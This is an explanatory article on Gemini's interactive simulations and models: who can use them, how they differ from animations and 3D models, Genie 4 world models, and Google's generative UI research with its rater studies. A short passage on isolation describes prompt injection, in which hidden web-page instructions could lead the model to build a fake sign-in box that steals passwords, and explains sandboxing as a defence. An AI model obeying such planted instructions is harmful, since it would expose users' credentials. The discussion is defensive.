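# Interactive 3D models and simulations in Gemini's chat

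## What Google released, and who can use it

The Gemini app is Google's chatbot, available on the web and on phones. On 9 April 2026 Google began letting the app include small programs in some of its answers, which users can operate inside the chat. If a user asks about a molecule, the app can show a model of it that the user can rotate. If a user asks about the Moon, the app can show it orbiting the Earth, with controls for the Moon's speed and the strength of gravity. Google calls these programs interactive simulations and models. A simulation computes how a system behaves from stated rules and current settings, and shows the result.

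In *The Gemini app can now generate interactive simulations and models* (2026), an announcement of a few sentences, Google tells users to ask the app to "show me" or "help me visualize" a complex concept. Google wrote that earlier responses were "largely just text with static diagrams". The main example is the Moon's orbit. The user sets the Moon's initial velocity and the strength of gravity, by dragging a slider or typing an exact number, and immediately sees the resulting orbit.

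The Verge, a technology news site, also asked for the Moon orbiting the Earth that week and got a similar result. According to a summary by AI Directory, Gemini produced a 3D model with controls to change the orbit speed, show or hide the orbit line, and pause the motion. The summary does not list a gravity control. The topic alone therefore does not seem to determine which quantities a user can change, and someone who wants to vary gravity may have to ask for it.

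Other early examples moved beyond astronomy. Android Authority's *Google gives Gemini a powerful new way to help you understand* shows a request for the double-slit experiment, in which light passes through two narrow openings and forms a pattern of stripes. Gemini returned a simulation with controls for separate variables. The Decoder's *Google Gemini now generates interactive visualizations you can tweak and explore* includes a prompt unrelated to science, which asks Gemini to show how Google's AI-generated answers drain traffic from the web, given that only one percent of readers go on to the sources. The user supplied the one percent figure, so the resulting graphic illustrated the user's own premise.

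### Models, menus and web pages

A language model is an AI system trained to produce text in reply to what a user types, called the prompt. Code is also text, so a model that can describe an orbit can also write a program that draws one.

"Gemini" is the name of both the app and the family of language models it runs on. Google replaces the models every few months, sometimes faster, but keeps the app's name and address. Users choose a model from a menu in the box where they type. In April 2026 the options were Fast, Thinking and Pro. Google's help page about usage limits described Pro as an advanced model that "excels at complex math and coding prompts". Google did not explain why simulations needed Pro, but the reason may be that a simulation is a program, so its quality depends on how well the model writes code.

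The natural way to put a program inside a chat window is to write it as a web page. A web page reaches the browser as text, mostly in two languages. HTML describes what is on the page, such as a heading, a slider, or an empty rectangle to draw in. JavaScript gives the browser instructions to carry out. When the user drags the slider, the browser passes the new value to the JavaScript code, which can recalculate and redraw the picture dozens of times a second. The language model writes the page once and the user's own computer or phone runs it, so moving the slider does not require another answer from the model.

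Google did not name a programming language in its announcement. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing trade, judged that the code was "most likely JavaScript or a similar web-rendering language", running inside the chat interface. This is a guess, but a good one. Google says the sliders take effect instantly, which fits a program running in the browser much better than a model writing a new reply each time the user moves a slider.

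### Access in April 2026

Google wrote that the feature was "rolling out globally to all Gemini app users", but a footnote excluded Education and Workspace accounts, which are managed by schools and employers. Anyone with a personal account could use it in any country where the app was available, but they had to select Pro in the menu before asking. PPC Land contrasted this with November 2025, when Google first offered generated interfaces in its search engine and required a paid subscription in the United States.

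The announcement directs people to the website, gemini.google.com, and does not mention the phone app. Users probably also had to sign in. *Use Gemini Apps*, a Google help page from around August 2026, states that people must sign in to switch models. If the same rule applied in April, a visitor without an account could not have followed the announcement's instructions.

The Pro option in April was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) date its arrival in the app to 19 February 2026, seven weeks before simulations. When the earlier Gemini 3 Pro came to the app in November 2025, users selected it by choosing "Thinking". A month later, Google listed the same model as "Pro" and gave the "Thinking" label to a different one. Anyone comparing reports from different months therefore has to check which model the label referred to at the time.

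People who paid nothing could use Pro, but Google did not tell them how much. The help page on limits gave these allowances in the days after the launch:

| Plan | Pro | Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No paid plan | "Basic access", no number | "Basic access", no number |
| Google AI Plus | up to 30 prompts a day | up to 90 prompts a day |
| Google AI Pro | up to 100 prompts a day | up to 300 prompts a day |
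| Google AI Ultra | up to 500 prompts a day | up to 1,500 prompts a day |

(Google AI Pro, in the table, is a subscription. It shares a word with the Pro model option, but a user did not need the subscription to select the option.)

Google warned on the same page that limits could change without notice, and that if capacity changed, it might restrict people without a Pro or Ultra plan first. A user who reached the limit for the Pro model could continue the same chat with Fast. But the announcement offered simulations only with Pro, so the user presumably had to wait for the allowance to reset or pay for a larger one before making more. Corrections probably used up the allowance too, because asking for a missing slider or a repair to a broken one meant sending another prompt. Free users, whose quota was unknown, may therefore have had less access than the word "all" suggests.

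Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 750 million monthly users for the app on 4 February 2026, up from 650 million in October 2025 and 450 million in July 2025, according to PPC Land. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) reports that the figure had passed one billion by the end of that month. These figures count everyone who used the app for anything, so they set an upper limit on the audience for simulations but don't show how many people have made one.

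### The extension to Workspace

In late August, Google extended the feature to Workspace accounts, which it had previously excluded. Collab365's *Gemini app turns questions into interactive simulations in chat* (2026) dates the notice to 24 August. A day later, *Google expands Gemini's interactive models to even more users* (McNeal, 2026) reported that the feature was already available.

In the notice, Google (2026) repeated much of the April text and added examples, some closer to office work. Someone can ask how DNA works in 3D and then rotate and zoom into the structure, watch a pendulum's energy shift back and forth, or learn about cash burn rates (how fast a company spends its reserves) from an interactive table. Google also listed tables and grids alongside simulations as things a response may contain. The feature is thus broader than its headline, because Google counts a sortable table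 as an interactive visualization even though it doesn't simulate anything.

The feature is on by default for every organisation that has Gemini enabled. Neither administrators nor individual users have a separate setting for it. Administrators control it through their existing generative AI settings, which apply to the Gemini app and its related tools together.

According to the notice, the feature is available to all Workspace customers, subscribers to Workspace Individual (a plan for people who work alone) and users who meet "minimum age requirements". Usage limits apply, but the notice specifies neither the limits nor the minimum age. *Use Gemini Apps* states that work account holders must be 18 or over, and that school accounts work only if the institution's administrator has enabled the service.

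The April footnote excluded Education accounts by name. The August notice does not name them, but its phrase "All Google Workspace customers" most likely includes schools, because Google treats its Education plans as editions of Workspace and usually lists the eligible editions when it restricts a feature.

### Whether users still need to select Pro

The August notice gives the same instructions as April's, to ask Gemini to "show me" or "help me visualize", but omits the step of selecting Pro. Google may have dropped the requirement, or it may have left the step out to keep the notice short. Pro was still an option, since Google listed it in the app's menu around the same time, now next to Flash-Lite and Flash.

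Since then the menu has changed enough that the April instruction is hard to apply:

- In October, as Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*, reported, Google moved people on the free plan to models labelled "Auto". The label suggests that the app now does some of the choosing.
- A few days later Google gave paying subscribers a newer model, described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026). It went to the AI Pro and Ultra plans.
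- In November Google reorganised the list again when it added Gemini 4 Neon, according to the Polish technology site Spider's Web's *Menu w Gemini to był chaos. Google posprzątał i dorzucił mocną nowość* (2026).

By early December, Google was offering Gemini 4 Hydrogen to everyone in the Gemini app, Neon to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, and Carbon, the strongest model, only to Ultra subscribers, according to a Google text in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The same text describes a user who made a 3D koi pond, with a pagoda and lantern-lit bridges, using Hydrogen in the app. This is decent evidence that a model available to free users can now produce 3D scenes like this one. It does not prove that the "show me" feature runs on Hydrogen, because the app has other tools for writing programs and Google does not say which one the user made the pond with.

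The Pro requirement most likely described the menu as it was in April 2026 and no longer applies to free users in that form. Google's August notice neither repeats nor withdraws the requirement, so free users have to try a request to find out. The quality of the result may also depend on the plan, because subscribers now get stronger models than free users.

### Immersive Explorations

In late October 2026, Google added a second visual learning feature to the app, Immersive Explorations, which is easy to confuse with the first. It is a library of illustrated topics that a user examines layer by layer. *Google's Gemini can now make complex topics more fun* (Priyadarshini, 2026), published on 28 October, lists ancient trade routes, jet engines and lightning among the subjects.

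Gangwar (2026) reported in *Gemini's new 'immersive explorations' turn it into an interactive encyclopedia*, based on Google's own post, that the library of explorations opened with 20 topics in categories such as Medicine, Geology, Oceans and Spaceflight, and that users cannot create their own. Users can apparently select part of a picture and type a question about it, but Gangwar could judge this only from glimpses of the interface because the explorations failed to load in several browsers. Google labels the feature a beta, a version still in testing.

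The October library followed a more limited feature in the Gemini app. According to Google's release notes, on 19 May 2026 Gemini began showing high-resolution images that users could zoom into for layered information, but only in English, for specific topics and with Pro. The library covers similar material and is open to all users on the web and on phones, in six languages: English, Indonesian, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, French and Simplified Chinese. People with Google's Education plans find it in the app's student hub, a page of study tools where they can also make flashcards and quizzes. Holders of Workspace and personal accounts can reach it through a direct link.

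Immersive Explorations differs from the April simulations feature in what users can ask for and change. Gemini writes a new program for each simulation request, so users can ask about obscure topics as well as common ones, whereas in Immersive Explorations they choose from Google's list. The published descriptions of that library cover zooming, peeling back layers and asking questions about a detail, but not setting a quantity, such as the speed of a jet engine's fan, and watching the rest of the system respond.

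## The difference between an animation, a 3D model and a simulation

Google uses "simulation", "model" and "visualization" loosely for what the Gemini app produces. The results can look alike, but they fall into three kinds, which differ in what determines the picture.

An animation is a sequence of images fixed in advance. The user may be able to pause it or change its speed, but can't change what happens in it. A 3D model describes an object's shape, and the user can view it from any side. It doesn't have to include any rule for how the object behaves. A simulation includes such a rule, and the program applies it to the current settings to work out what to draw. The settings that the user can change, such as launch speed or the strength of gravity, are called parameters.

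Gemini can combine an animation, a 3D model and a simulation in one answer. For example, a simulated orbit may show the Earth as a 3D model, with an animation that makes it spin.

Researchers define simulations differently. *Learning Science Through Computer Games and Simulations* (National Research Council, 2011), an American report on science teaching, uses a definition similar to the one above, a computational model that lets users explore the effects of changing its parameters. *Design factors for educationally effective animations and simulations* (Plass, Homer and Hayward, 2009) uses a looser definition, which also includes displays that let the viewer change the playback speed and review the parts in any order. Many video players would nearly meet that definition. The stricter one is more useful here, because learners can't find out what causes something by playing it faster.

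Plass and colleagues' main example is a simulation under either definition. It shows gas molecules in a container, with sliders for temperature, pressure and volume. When a student locks the volume and raises the temperature, the program shows how the pressure changes and plots it on a chart. The rule is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is temperature measured from absolute zero, and R is a constant. If V and n stay the same, doubling T doubles P. The calculation doesn't involve time, so a simulation need not show events unfolding over time.

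### Testing a program by changing a setting

Users can often tell which kind of program they have without reading its code. They can predict how changing a setting should affect the outcome, then change it. If the picture responds as predicted, the program is probably computing the result. If only the speed or viewing angle changes, it may just be replaying a fixed sequence.

A free orbit simulation from PhET, a University of Colorado project, has both kinds of control. According to *Gravity and Orbits Tips for Teachers* (Rouinfar, 2021), users can change the playback speed, zoom in, and show the orbits, which are meant to change only what the user sees. Users can also turn gravity off, drag an arrow to change a body's velocity, or set its mass to between half and twice the real value, which should change how the bodies move.

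Rouinfar suggests challenges for students that work equally well as tests of a program Gemini has written. One is to predict what happens to the Earth's orbit if the Sun's mass doubles. Another is to find three ways to change how many days the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Students can also draw what would happen without gravity; the Moon, for example, would move off in a straight line.

The same method works for other things people have asked Gemini to show. Neowin's *Gemini now lets you generate 3D models and interactive charts, here's how* lists the controls for the double-slit experiment as wavelength, wave speed and slit separation. In The Verge's *Google's Gemini AI can answer your questions with 3D models and simulations*, Roth (2026) suggests asking for a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. The table gives some changes to try, if the program has a control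 for them.

| Subject | Change to make | What a correct simulation should show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Double slit | Move the slits closer together | The stripes spread further apart |
| Double slit | Change the wave speed but not the wavelength | The stripes stay where they are |
| Pendulum | Lengthen it | It swings more slowly |
| Double pendulum | Start a large swing from a very slightly different angle | The motion looks the same at first, then becomes completely different |

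A change that should have no effect, like the one to the wave speed, is a useful test. A program that moves the stripes whenever the user touches any slider would look responsive, but its rule would be wrong.

The test can mislead if, for example, a program stores a few finished outcomes and shows whichever is nearest to the user's setting. Typing an unusual number, if the program accepts one, makes this easier to catch.

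Playback speed can also affect the result when it shouldn't. A simulation of motion usually advances in short intervals, called time steps, and recalculates everything at each one. Rouinfar warns that on one screen of the PhET program, a faster playback setting lengthens the time step, which can put bodies that pass very close to each other on different paths. This is a calculation error, not an effect of gravity. It is also a sign that the program is a real simulation, because a recording would show the same paths at any speed.

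Passing the test shows that a program contains some rule linking the setting to the outcome, but not that the rule is accurate.

### Two versions of the Moon's orbit

In Google's example, the program has to calculate the Moon's path from the initial velocity and the strength of gravity that the user sets. For any given distance and strength of gravity, only one starting speed produces a circular orbit. Below that speed the Moon drops closer to the Earth, and above it the Moon swings further out or, if it starts fast enough, never returns.

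In The Verge's Moon example, Roth could change the Moon's speed, pause it, hide the orbit line, zoom in and rotate the view. A program can offer all of these controls without calculating gravity.

A sample program in three.js' *Scene Graph*, a page from the manual for a library of code that draws 3D scenes in a browser, shows how. The programmer puts an invisible pivot at the centre of the Earth and attaches the Moon two units away from it. Each time the browser redraws the picture, the program turns the pivot a little further, and the Moon moves round with it in a perfect circle. The manual is open about the shortcut: the real bodies use physics, but "we'll fake it with a scene graph". (A scene graph is the arrangement of pivots and objects.)

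The sample program gives the Earth and Moon no mass and applies no force to them. The Moon still looks like it is in orbit, but it goes round the Earth only twice a year because the code turns every pivot at the same rate. The real Moon goes round about thirteen times a year.

Roth's controls would be easy to add to this program. The speed slider would set how fast the pivot turns, and the pause button would stop it. The orbit line would be a circle with a radius of two units, which the user could hide. Zooming and rotating would only move the viewpoint.

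This program also follows a rule, since it calculates the Moon's position from the time, but the programmer has already decided that the path is a circle. In a simulation with gravity, the programmer supplies the starting position, the velocity and the law of gravity, and the path is a circle only if those produce one.

None of this proves that Gemini gave Roth a dot on a circle, since the PhET program also has a playback control and does calculate gravity. But without a control for gravity or launch speed, a user can test little. The simplest remedy is to ask Gemini to add one and see whether using it changes the path.

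The difference matters most to someone who doesn't already know the physics. Suppose a student drags the speed slider and the Moon goes round twice as fast on the same circle. That is correct if the slider speeds up time, but a student who thinks it changes the Moon's own speed will learn something false, because the Moon would leave that circle if it moved twice as fast under the same gravity. An animation can still be a good way to show that the Moon goes round the Earth, but it can't help the student find out why the orbit has its shape or what would change it.

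### DNA, cash burn and fractals

The DNA structure in Google's August notice is a 3D model. Rotating it changes the user's view of the molecule but not the molecule itself. Google's April announcement makes a similar distinction in passing, in the phrase "rotating a molecule or simulating a complex physics system". An accurate shape is enough for a learner who wants to know how DNA's two strands wind around each other.

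Now suppose Gemini adds a slider labelled "unzip", which pulls the two strands apart. If the program only moves each strand along a path it already contains, much as a viewer drags a video forwards and backwards, the result is an animation of a 3D model. It feels like a simulation because the user controls the movement.

It would be a simulation if the slider instead set the temperature, the user could edit the sequence, and the program calculated which stretches of DNA separated. Heat separates the strands of real DNA, and the temperature needed depends partly on the sequence. The strands are joined by pairs of chemical units, and G–C pairs hold more firmly than A–T pairs. The user could test the simulation by replacing A–T pairs with G–C pairs, after which the strands should need more heat to separate.

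Google's interactive table of cash burn rates shows no physical object, but it may involve a real calculation. A simulation doesn't need a physical object, and the National Research Council includes financial markets among the things that people simulate. Whether the table counts as a simulation depends on whether users can change its figures or only sort them, which Google's notice doesn't specify.

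A table of a company's cash is a simple simulation if it recalculates when the user changes the figures. It applies a stated rule to the current settings and shows how the balance changes, though most people would call it a calculator or a spreadsheet. For example, a company with $600,000 that spends $50,000 a month more than it earns will run out of money in 12 months, or in 15 if it cuts that gap to $40,000. The table leaves out a great deal, such as customers who pay late, and a user needs to know that before relying on it.

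Fractals are harder to classify. A fractal is a shape that repeats a pattern at smaller and smaller scales, like a tree whose branches divide again and again. In the example from Neowin, the user can change the angle between branches, the length of each branch relative to the last, and the number of repetitions. The program computes a new picture from a rule, so it passes the test. But unless the tree represents the growth of a real plant, the program isn't working out how a system behaves, and the result is closer to a 3D model whose shape the program calculates. The label makes little difference to a learner here, because the rule is what they are meant to learn and they can see what it does.

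### Files for printing and design

People also use "3D model" to mean a file that describes a shape for a 3D printer or design software. STL, a common format for printing, lists the triangles that make up an object's surface. Design files often record exact dimensions too, and in some, changing one measurement updates the rest of the shape.

Unlike a picture in a chat, a file like this lets a manufacturer make the part and an engineer measure it or check whether it fits another part. The shape Gemini draws only has to look right on a screen, so it may have gaps or the wrong proportions and still serve its purpose. Google's announcement describes visualizations inside the chat and does not mention exporting them as printing or design files.

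A 3D model's file alone usually can't show how the object behaves. An engineer can load the design of a bridge into another program and calculate how it bends under a load, but that program supplies the rule for bending. Checking the file for errors therefore means looking for mistakes in its geometry, such as a wrong length or a hole in the surface.

### World models such as Genie 4

Google also uses the word "simulation" for a quite different technology, a system called Genie 4. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, announced it on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*), and it opened to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). A user describes a place in words or supplies an image, then moves through the resulting scene and changes it by typing further instructions.

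Genie 4 is a world model, an AI system that predicts how an environment will change and how a user's actions will affect it. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) explained how the previous version worked. The system created many frames a second, each based on the description, the earlier frames and the user's latest action. It had no explicit 3D model of the place. If a user looked away from a tree and back again, the tree was still there because the system used earlier frames to draw the new one. Genie 4 probably works similarly, although Google has added other Gemini models to help keep the scene coherent.

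This method can show things that would be very hard to program by hand for a single chat answer. The examples on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page show objects colliding, water flowing and people moving. They include a skier racing down an alpine course, cloth rippling over a meadow, and a robot arm dispensing liquid into a lab plate. A short program could simulate the skier as a block on a slope, but it couldn't reproduce the spray of snow or the shaking camera.

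Genie 4 also responds to changes that nobody recorded in advance, so it isn't an animation. Unlike the Moon program, it doesn't run on rules that someone wrote. Whatever it has learned about falling objects is spread across the numbers in a neural network, and no line of code contains the strength of gravity. A user can type a request for weaker gravity and may get a convincing scene, but has no direct way to set gravity to half its normal value and know that the system used that value.

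Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that a Gemini model breaks a complicated request into smaller steps and adjusts them as the scene develops. These steps, the one readable part, set out which events should happen but don't supply a law of motion that would determine how fast a dropped ball falls.

The scenes are also short. Gangwar reported that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, while Google DeepMind gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction. Details can drift and objects may not stay the same, especially after several complicated changes. A program that calculates an orbit can run for hours. Its errors may also build up, but a programmer can check for this by shortening the time step, running the program again from the same starting point and seeing how much the path changes.

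This makes errors much easier to trace in a written simulation. If the Moon spirals into the Earth when it shouldn't, someone who can read the code can look for the line that calculates gravity, compare it with the textbook formula and correct it. An observer could time a falling ball in Genie 4 and discover that it falls too slowly, but would have no such line to correct.

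## How Gemini turns a question into a running program

Google has published the design of a research system in which a Gemini model answers a question by writing a small web page, which the user's browser then runs. Google calls this generative UI (user interface) because the model writes the answer's interface as well as its content. The simulations feature Google released in April 2026 does much the same job, but Google has not published its design. The research system is the best available guide to how the feature works, though the link between the two is an inference.

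### From Gemini 3 to the April feature

Google released its Gemini 3 model on 18 November 2025 and introduced generated interfaces in two products the same day. One was AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions in a chat. Google said the model determines whether an interactive tool would help with the topic and, if so, writes one and adds it to the answer. Google's examples were a calculator for comparing two mortgages and a simulation of the three-body problem (how three objects, such as stars, move under one another's gravity).

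PPC Land quotes Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, who used AI Mode while teaching his daughter about lift. AI Mode produced a window with arrows running over a wing, and sliders that adjusted the wing and showed the resulting lift. Stein did not explain how the program calculated the lift.

The other product was the Gemini app. Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app* introduces two experiments there. Visual layout arranges photos and modules in a magazine style. In dynamic view, the model designs and codes an interface for each prompt, such as a gallery of Van Gogh's paintings with context from his life for each one.

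To use dynamic view, users had to open the Gemini website on a computer, click "Tools" and choose it from a menu before typing a prompt, according to Google's help page *Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps*. Dynamic view did not work in the mobile app, and some users had access to only one of the two experiments.

The April feature dropped the special mode, so users could ask in an ordinary chat. Google also kept developing the Search version. In *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), published in May, Google promised everyone who uses Search free generated layouts with interactive visuals and simulations, starting that summer.

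The evidence that the April feature was developed from the research system is good but indirect. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) describes dynamic view as "built upon" the paper's system. Google's AI Mode announcement refers readers to the same research, and Google credited "new advances from Google Research" in the app's release notes for dynamic view. But Google named no paper or method in its April announcement. PPC Land's description of the April feature as an extension of generative UI was its own interpretation.

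The "visual elements" that Google Workspace (2026) listed in its August notice closely match those Google had listed for AI Mode nine months earlier. The match is weak evidence about the underlying code, because companies reuse marketing text.

Dynamic view builds the whole response as an interface, whereas AI Mode puts a simulation into a longer answer. The April feature looks more like AI Mode in this respect. If Google reused the research system, it probably changed the instructions, since the model in the published example is told to return a web page and preferably no other text.

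### What the model reads before it starts

The research system uses Gemini 3 Pro with three additions. Leviathan and colleagues gave the model detailed system instructions, which it receives before every user's prompt, and tools, including web search and image generation. They also wrote post-processors, ordinary programs that repair common faults in the model's output.

A paper published alongside the researchers' announcement includes an example of the instructions, from an early prototype. The example is about 3,000 words long and has five parts: a philosophy, worked examples, a planning procedure, technical rules, and details that the system fills in each time, such as the date and the user's approximate location. The technical rules make up most of the text.

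The model is meant to build an application for almost any question. If someone asks for the time in Tel Aviv, it should make a working clock. It should avoid long stretches of text and leave out any button that doesn't do anything. Building an application would be excessive in an ordinary chat, because most people who ask for the time want only the time. That may be why Google tells users of the April feature to say "show me" or "help me visualize".

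One of the worked examples is a simulation. If the user types only "ant colony", the model should not just describe ants. It should write a two-dimensional simulation that meets these requirements:

- The page draws the ants with JavaScript, on a canvas (the browser's blank drawing area) or with SVG, a format for shapes.
- The ants move around and look for food.
- The user can change quantities such as the number of ants and the food sources, with sliders or buttons.
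- Figures or graphs update as the simulation runs.
- The page looks appealing and works.

This short specification describes the controls in far more detail than the ants. Many real ants leave scent trails that lead others to food, and a learner might most want to see those trails. A program in which every ant wandered at random until it came across food would meet all five requirements without showing any trails. The model has to supply the biology from its training or from a search.

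### From two words to a running colony

The researchers ask the model to plan in notes hidden from the user before it writes any code. For "ant colony", the model would first interpret the request and choose a kind of application. It would then plan the content, identify the facts and pictures it needed, and run its searches. Next it would list about a dozen possible features, such as a slider for the number of ants or a graph of the food collected, discard the weak or unverified ones, and combine the rest.

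For any prompt that needs current data or concerns a particular person, place, organisation or event, the model must search and must not rely on memory. Search results should support every factual claim on the page. These rules suit a biography or a travel plan, but they help less with a simulation, where an error is more likely to be in the arithmetic than in a statement that a search could confirm. Under the published instructions, the model should think carefully through the program's logic, but it doesn't have to compare the program's behaviour with a known result.

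The model then writes a single, complete HTML page containing the code for the ants, the slider, the graph and most of the styling. The main exception is Tailwind, a library of ready-made styles that the page loads from another site. The page may also load a sound library if it needs music or effects.

A program that met the ant colony specification could work like this. The JavaScript keeps a list of ants and records each one's position, direction and whether it is carrying food. Dozens of times a second, the program goes through the list, moving each ant a short distance and turning it slightly. If an ant has reached food, the program marks it as carrying food and points it towards the nest. When that ant arrives, the program adds one to the total. After each pass through the list, it redraws the canvas and extends the graph. If the user moves the slider from 50 ants to 200, the program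 adds 150 entries to the list and starts moving them on the next pass.

If the page needs a picture, the model writes a web address that contains a description of the picture. When the browser loads the page, it requests that address from Google's server, which generates or finds an image. The model never handles the finished picture, which saves time.

Before the page reaches the user, the post-processors go over it. The researchers list nine. Some insert things that the model can't know, such as the key that lets a page use Google Maps. Others repair faults that language models tend to make:

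- The model adds a citation mark in the middle of JavaScript, where the browser would try to read it as code. The post-processor removes it.
- The model refers to an icon that doesn't exist. The post-processor deals with common cases.
- The model writes a quotation mark or similar character where the browser would misread it. The post-processor rewrites the character in a safe form.

One post-processor adds a few lines of JavaScript that detect and report errors while the page runs in the user's browser. These lines can reveal a crash, but they report nothing if the ants walk through walls or the food total goes down when it should go up, because the browser has carried out the code exactly as written. None of the nine post-processors tests whether a simulation behaves correctly.

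In *Automating the Application of HCI Principles*, Conklin, Capra and North (2026) propose writing established design rules for human–computer interaction (HCI) into files that the model reads, then turning the same files into automatic tests. A page would fail if its text had too little contrast or if someone couldn't operate it from a keyboard. They acknowledge that code from language models is "notoriously difficult to verify". Their tests would catch an unusable slider but not one connected to the wrong formula.

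Finally, the browser lays out the page and starts the JavaScript. The model does nothing more unless the user asks for a change. The instructions then require it to modify its existing program but send back the whole page, not only the altered lines. Someone who gets a Moon without a gravity slider can ask for one, but has to wait while the model rewrites the whole page, and the model may introduce a new fault in a part that worked before.

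Because Gemini writes a page for each request, it isn't limited to a list of permitted topics, unlike ChatGPT's interactive lessons, which cover a fixed set.

### Why generated code needs isolation

Under the instructions, the page's JavaScript must not access the page that surrounds it or store data in the browser.

A browser can show one web page inside another, in a frame called an iframe. Code in the inner page can refer to the outer one as "window.parent" and to the outermost page as "window.top". The researchers forbid both. If the simulation ran in a page inside the chat, and the browser treated the two pages as parts of the same site, the simulation's code could read the conversation, alter it on the screen or press the chat's buttons.

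The storage rule covers localStorage and sessionStorage, two small stores that the browser keeps separately for each site. Data in localStorage remains after the user closes the page, while data in sessionStorage lasts only as long as the tab. A generated program that shared a store with the chat could read or overwrite the chat's saved data.

Normally nobody reads the model's code before the browser runs it, so Google can't rely on each program being harmless. The research system also searches the web, which brings text by strangers into the model's input. An attacker could hide instructions for the model on a web page, a trick known as prompt injection. If the model followed them, the simulation might include a false sign-in box that sent the user's password to the attacker.

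Google Cloud's developer guide *What is Generative UI?* lists trust boundaries among the issues to settle before releasing such a product. It also describes a related technology in which outside services supply HTML that runs in sandboxed iframes. A sandbox is a set of restrictions that the browser enforces. With the strictest settings, the browser treats the page inside the iframe as if it came from an unrelated site and blocks its code from reading the outer page or the site's stored data. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), which reviews research on having models write software from plain descriptions, calls strict isolation "essential" because the models can produce arbitrary and possibly unsafe code.

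Instructions to the model can't replace a sandbox, since a model sometimes fails to follow them and an attacker may try to make it fail. The two rules may also be meant to prevent crashes. In a strict sandbox, code that tries to use localStorage causes an error, which can stop the whole program.

Google did not explain in its April announcement how the app isolates simulations. A sandboxed iframe is the usual method and would fit what users see, but this too is an inference.

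Isolation prevents the page from saving anything itself, so someone who finds a good orbit and then reloads may have to set the sliders again. In May 2026 Google also announced that Search would build trackers and dashboards, such as one for planning a wedding, that people could return to over weeks. A tracker has to keep its data somewhere, so that product needs more than the early prototype allowed. The isolation also can't be complete, because the page still has to fetch its styles and pictures over the internet.

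### What raters preferred

To find out whether people liked the results, the researchers needed pages to compare them with, so they hired web designers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to build pages for the same prompts. Google calls the resulting dataset PAGEN.

The main set of prompts came from LMArena, a site where the public compares answers from different chatbots. The researchers drew 100 at random and removed 8 that seemed nonsensical or sensitive, leaving 92. They also put together their own set of 100 prompts, which they call information-seeking. Two raters judged each result, and the researchers did not consider how long each page took to generate.

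On the LMArena prompts, raters preferred the generated page to a typical chatbot answer, formatted with headings and lists, 82.8% of the time. Against the human designers' pages, the generated page won 35.3% of comparisons, lost 50.0% and tied 14.7%. The researchers accurately describe their results as "at least comparable in 50% of cases", but that figure counts ties as well as wins.

The second set produced the same order, with wider gaps:

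| Generated page compared with | Generated page won | Generated page lost | Neither won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page by a human designer | 30.0% | 55.5% | 14.5% |
| Top result in Google Search | 73.5% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Formatted text | 90.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Plain text | 95.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Here the generated pages were at least comparable to the designers' in 44.5% of cases. With only about 200 judgements in each set, the difference from 50% could be due to chance.

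The researchers also give each format an Elo rating, a system devised for ranking chess players. The gap between two ratings predicts how one side will do against the other. If the gap is d points, the expected score of the higher-rated side is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Generated pages had an Elo rating 298.5 points higher than formatted text on the LMArena prompts. That gap gives them an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−298.5/400)), or about 85%, against formatted text.

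That is close to the 82.8% of comparisons that the generated pages won. The two figures can differ slightly because Elo counts a tie as half a win and fits one set of ratings to every pair of formats at once. In the second set, the expected and actual scores nearly match once ties are counted. The designers' pages rated 94.2 Elo points above the generated ones, which implies an expected score of 63%. They won 55.5% of those comparisons, and half of the ties adds 7.25 percentage points, for a score of just under 63%.

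The researchers contacted 34 freelance designers, 18 of whom accepted, and paid $100 to $130 for a page that typically took three to five hours. They refused to answer questions about ambiguous prompts but allowed the designers to use AI tools, and some did. The pages are a fair sample of competent freelance work at short notice. The comparison doesn't show how a generated simulation would compare with one that physicists and teachers had spent months refining.

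The prompts are a bigger problem for anyone interested in simulations. The second set includes "Taylor Swift", "orange shoes", "Which phone is the best?" and many requests to plan holidays. Only a handful of the 100 clearly call for a simulation, among them the Ising model (a simplified model of magnetism), "billiard with the planets" and an interactive solar system for a primary school. Raters can prefer a page about orange shoes because of its pictures, so the overall percentages are weak evidence of whether they would prefer a generated orbit to a good written explanation of one.

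*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), a separate study, suggests that the subject matters. People preferred generated interfaces to a conventional chat answer 84.0% of the time overall, but only 50.0% in a math-heavy subject. The study attributes this to how well step-by-step text explains mathematics. Generated interfaces also did better with detailed requests (80.0%) than with short ones (73.0%), and many "show me" requests are short.

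Two raters per result are also too few to show how much tastes vary. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of generated mobile screens, to measure individual preferences and adapt interfaces to them. People could prefer generated pages on average even if a sizeable group would rather read.

### The model matters more than the instructions

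Leviathan and colleagues also ran their system with older models. Errors appeared in 60% and 29% of the outputs from two Gemini 2.0 models, but in none from the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. A product like the April feature would have been hard to release on the Gemini 2.0 models, however good the instructions were.

The instructions made a smaller difference. On the information-seeking prompts, the full text rated 63 points higher than a minimal version. By the same Elo formula, that gives it an expected score of about 59%, compared with 50% if the extra instructions had made no difference. Removing only the philosophy lowered the rating by 91 points, more than cutting the instructions to the minimum did. The 28-point difference between the two shortened versions is small and may not mean anything, but Gemini 3 could evidently build a decent page from very little guidance.

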